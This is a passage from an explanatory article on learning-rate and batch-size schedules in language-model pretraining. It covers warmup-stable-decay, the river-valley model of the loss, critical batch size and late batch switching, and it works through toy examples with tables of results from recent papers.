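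The most important limitation is that the runs had equal numbers of steps, so a run with a batch size of 512 used eight times as much text as one with a batch size of 64. When Vyas and colleagues plotted their results for the synthetic pictures against the number of examples instead of steps, larger batches did worse.

### A river between steep walls

Engineers now train many language models with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls quickly at the end. The older cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually over the whole run, so engineers must choose the run's length in advance. With warmup-stable-decay, they can extend the constant phase indefinitely and produce a finished model from any point in it with a short decay.

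The loss on this schedule stays higher than on a cosine schedule during the constant phase, then drops sharply during the decay and often ends lower. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this by modeling the loss landscape as a river valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downstream. A large learning rate moves the weights quickly downstream while noise bounces them between the walls. The decay then lets them settle near the floor.

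A small example separates the two effects. Let the loss be

L = 5 − 0.1y + ½(x₁² + … + x₂₀²)

where y is the distance downstream and the 20 x's are positions between the walls. Each step moves y by 0.1η, which lowers the floor by 0.01η. Suppose that noise with variance 1 acts on each x and that batches contain one example. By the noise-floor formula for a parabola, each x then adds about η/4 to the loss. The table shows the result of 1,000 steps, starting on the floor at y = 0.

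| Learning rate | Loss on the floor | Added by noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 4.90 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| 0.1 throughout | 4.00 | 0.53 | 4.53 |
| 0.1, then 0.01 for the last 100 steps | 4.09 | 0.11 | 4.20 |

After 500 steps, the large learning rate has a slightly higher total loss than the small one, 5.03 against 5.00. But its floor, the loss without the noise, has fallen to 4.50, against 4.95 for the small rate. Decaying the large rate late in training means the floor falls 0.09 less than it otherwise would, but it removes most of the loss that noise adds.

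The benefit here comes entirely from the longer steps, not from the noise. Without the noise, the large learning rate would have ended at 4.00. The noise is tolerable because decaying the learning rate later can remove its effect.

Wen, Li and colleagues found signs of this shape in real language models. Along the straight line between two checkpoints from the constant phase, the loss dips as it would across a valley, while between two from the decay phase it falls steadily. Liu and colleagues measured how much the noise raises the loss in GPT-2-small by lowering the learning rate from 0.0006 to various final values over the last 1,000 of 10,000 steps. Except at the smallest final rates, the final loss was close to 3.145 + 110η, where η is the final learning rate, so keeping the rate at 0.0006 would add about 0.066. The best final rate was about 0.00005. With lower final rates, the learning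 rate fell too fast for the weights to settle.

Liu and colleagues also derived the learning-rate schedule that removes noise fastest in a parabolic valley. The schedule halves the learning rate immediately and then lowers it in proportion to 1/(1 + t/h), where t is the number of steps since the decay began and h is 2 divided by the product of the curvature and the original rate. In the example, h is 20 steps, and this decay would end at a loss of 4.17 instead of 4.20.

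The single river is an idealization. The theorems of Wen, Li and colleagues assume one nearly flat direction, with much higher curvature in all the others. Liu and colleagues estimate that only about 5 million of GPT-2-small's 124 million directions are steep, which would make the valley floor very broad. The explanation of learning-rate decay still works, because it requires only steep walls and slow progress between them.

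Warmup has a different purpose, which is to keep the loss from spiking early in training. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* that curvature is very high just after the first update and then falls quickly. A large learning rate while curvature is still high overshoots and makes the loss spike. Within a certain range, larger peak learning rates needed proportionally longer warmups.

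### How much data a larger batch costs

Engineers can also reduce noise by enlarging the batch, which uses more text per step. In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described this trade-off with a formula that Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, give as

(E/E_min − 1)(S/S_min − 1) = 1

Here E is the amount of data and S the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, and E_min and S_min are the smallest possible values of each. Since E is the batch size B times S, the formula simplifies to

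E = E_min + B·S_min

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, the minimum amount of data divided by the minimum number of steps. A run at that size needs twice as much data and twice as many steps as those minimums. If the minimums are 10 billion tokens and 10,000 steps, the critical batch size is 1 million tokens.

| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Data (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion |
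| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |

Zhou, Huang and colleagues found that in the constant phase of warmup-stable-decay, smaller batches needed less data to reach a high loss but more to reach a low one. This contradicts the formula, which implies that a smaller batch always needs less data. Smaller batches need more data at low losses because their noise floor is higher. In the earlier single-valley example at η = 0.1, training with a batch of one cannot settle below an average excess loss of about 0.026, however long it runs, and reaching about 0.005 takes a batch of five.

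For models with 122 million to 1 billion weights, they found that both the smallest workable batch and the most data-efficient one grow as the loss falls. They then trained a model with a batch of 2 million tokens, raising it to 4, 5 and then 6 million at intervals of 125 billion tokens. Its training loss stayed below that of a run with a fixed batch of 4 million. Both runs kept the learning rate constant. A final decay would also have lowered the noise, so the gap might have been smaller in a finished model.

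### When to switch to larger batches

GPT-3, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 all increased their batch size during training. The river example suggests that the increase can come very late. With η = 0.1, 1,000 steps with batches of ten use 10,000 examples and end at a loss of 4.05. Using batches of one for the first 980 steps and batches of ten for the last 20 uses 1,180 examples and ends at 4.06. The small batches move the weights just as far downstream, and the effect of their noise fades quickly after the switch.

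Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, observed the same effect in language models. Soon after a switch to a larger batch, the loss matched that of a run that had used the larger batch from the start. In one run they raised the batch size in three steps, from 640 to 2,560 sequences, and the loss caught up after each increase.

They explain this with a formula for linear regression. If t is the learning rate times the number of steps and b(τ) is the batch size at time τ, the excess loss is roughly

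t^(−s) + ησ² ∫₀ᵗ (t − τ + 1)^(−(2 − 1/β)) / b(τ) dτ

The first term is the loss that remains without noise. The second adds up all past noise, giving older noise less weight. A smaller s means a harder task, and β describes how quickly curvature falls from one direction to the next. When s is below 1 − 1/β, the best schedule keeps the batch small for most of the run. For easier tasks, larger batches help much sooner.

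At s = 0.3 and β = 1.5, the task is just on the hard side. Halving the first term takes about ten times as much training. The extra loss from the small batches halves whenever the time since the switch grows eightfold. Because this time is measured from the switch and not from the start of training, a run can catch up with the large-batch curve before that curve has fallen much further.

Wang, Li and colleagues compared different times for switching batch size, using equal amounts of data. Switching after about 70% of the tokens worked best, and late switching beat both early switching and a constant batch size in all their settings. Their largest model had 1.1 billion weights, used 291 million of them for each token, and trained on 1 trillion tokens. The main runs had a constant learning rate, but the catch-up effect held approximately in preliminary tests with cosine decay.

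Zhou, Sun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with models of 93 million and 170 million weights. They started with batches of 0.49 million tokens and quadrupled the batch size whenever progress slowed. A run that ended with batches of 7.8 million tokens used about a quarter as much data as a run that kept that batch size throughout, and it reached nearly the same loss.

They also found that multiplying the batch size by 16 had almost the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 16. Multiplying the batch size by 4 and dividing the learning rate by 4, which gives the same noise scale, also had almost the same effect. In the river example with 1,000 examples, batches of ten at η = 0.1 likewise end at 4.95, the same as batches of one at η = 0.01. Both runs cover the same distance downstream at the same noise scale.

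Zhou, Sun and colleagues argue that large batches help because less noise favors deeper basins, while more noise favors wider ones. The loss rose more slowly around the weights of their small-batch runs, as this predicts. But their formula describes the long-run distribution of the weights after many crossings between basins, and the loss caught up soon after each switch. A simpler explanation is that large batches reduce bouncing within one valley. The researchers acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain why the curves merge.

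### Does the noise itself grow?

Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, propose that larger batches become useful because gradient noise grows as the weights move away from their starting values. They fitted the variance of the noise at distance r with

G² + k²·rᵃ

The exponent a was 0.98 for a model with 100 million weights, 1.38 for 600 million and 1.49 for 1 billion. In the fit for the 1-billion-weight model, the variance at a distance of 1,000 is about 3.6 times its initial value. The scheduler rounds this ratio up to the next power of two, then multiplies the batch size by the result and Adam's learning rate by the square root of the result. Here, those factors are 4 and 2.

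The table shows the loss on unseen text after training on about 20 tokens per weight.

| Weights | Small batch | Large batch | Growing batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.461 | 3.514 | 3.435 |
| 600 million | 2.919 | 2.871 | 2.848 |
| 1 billion | 2.685 | 2.670 | 2.633 |

The growing batch did best at every size and took only 5% to 9% as many steps as the small batch. The batch must have grown early, because a run with 9% as many steps can have used the starting batch size for at most 9% of its data. The table compares the scheduler only with fixed batches, so it cannot show whether growing early is better than growing late. The learning rate also followed a cosine decay, which by itself reduces noise at the end.

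The noise measurements are weaker evidence than the training results. Fazla and colleagues moved untrained weights in random directions, with larger moves in the output layer, and measured the noise at the resulting weights. Training moves the weights in directions that lower the loss, and the noise may change differently along that route.

### Cleaner data and a smaller batch

After pretraining, many developers continue training on a smaller, carefully selected set of text, a stage called midtraining. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* that the batch should shrink again at this stage. They extend the formula of Wang, Li and colleagues by letting the noise variance σ² fall when the data get cleaner. If σ² falls to a quarter of its earlier value, a batch a quarter as large gives the same noise per step and allows four times as many steps on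 the same text.

They tested this on a model with 15 billion weights that uses 2.4 billion of them for each token. The table shows the model's average score on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Batch size | Ordinary pretraining data | Cleaner data |
|---|---|---|
| 4k throughout | 32.6 | 46.7 |
| 4k rising to 8k | 33.8 | 47.7 |
| 1k rising to 8k | 33.2 | 49.1 |
| 2k throughout | not tested | 46.9 |

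Reducing the batch size helped on the cleaner data but not on the ordinary data. On the cleaner data, the constant batch of 2k took the most steps but did worse than both rising schedules, so extra steps alone do not explain the gain, and the run also needed low noise at the end.

For training on 108 billion tokens of cleaner data, the full schedule kept the batch size at 512 for about a quarter of the data, raised it to 4,096 and then lowered the learning rate. The resulting model scored 51.5, compared with 49.8 for warmup-stable-decay and 48.5 for cosine decay, both with a constant batch size of 4,096. On public data, a model with 600 million weights scored 18.5, compared with 15.2 under the best conventional schedule.

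Lower noise may not be the whole reason. The public data was mathematics and code, so the model was also learning new material and may have had further to go, as it does early in pretraining. Small batches could help for that reason even if the noise had not changed. Zhu and colleagues note that the noise variance in their formula cannot be observed directly in language-model training. Temporarily raising the learning rate might also give much of the same benefit, since batch size and learning rate had nearly interchangeable effects in experiments by Zhou, Sun and colleagues.

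### Equal steps, equal data or equal time

*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* reports results that seem to contradict those of Vyas and colleagues. For a model with 30 million weights trained on 600 million tokens, all four optimizers tested did best with the smallest batches. But every run used the same amount of data, so a run with one sequence per batch took 512 times as many steps as a run with 512 sequences per batch, though each step was noisier.

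In a model with 1.3 billion weights, plain SGD with one sequence per batch matched AdamW with 512 sequences per batch. AdamW used standard settings from earlier work because tuning it would have taken too much compute. At 124 million weights, where every optimizer had a tuned learning rate, SGD did slightly worse than AdamW, while Adam with one sequence per batch matched AdamW. SGD may therefore have matched AdamW at the larger size partly because AdamW was untuned.

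Adam's decay factor also needs adjusting for small batches, because its running average of squared slopes should cover the same number of tokens at every batch size. A factor of 0.95 per step with batches of 512 sequences becomes 0.9999 with batches of one sequence. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* attributes some earlier failures of small batches to leaving this factor unchanged.

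The length of training matters too. In the river example, a run on D examples with a constant learning rate ends at a loss of about

5 − (η/B)·(0.01D − 5)

The term 0.01D comes from progress along the floor, and the 5 inside the second bracket comes from noise. For D above 500, a smaller batch ends at a lower loss because the extra steps reduce the loss by more than the noise raises it. A real valley floor gets flatter as training goes on, so each further step reduces the loss by less, while the noise raises it as much as before. This fits the advantage of small batches at 20 tokens per weight and the benefit of increasing the batch size late in runs with hundreds of tokens per weight. The results of Fazla and colleagues fit less well, because their larger models did better with large batches even at 20 tokens per weight. If Adam's decay factor stayed the same, that may have hurt their small-batch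 runs, but the advantage of large batches could also be real.

Very small batches also slow the processing of text because they leave processors waiting for data. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* recommends the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully busy, which can be a few thousand tokens on one device and many millions on a large cluster. Zhu and colleagues' small-batch phase lengthened training by 10% to 20%. Fazla and colleagues cut the number of steps by more than 90% but the training time by only 20% to 40%, because each step processed more text. A developer with plenty of text and a tight deadline should therefore enlarge the batch earlier than one whose supply of good text is running out.
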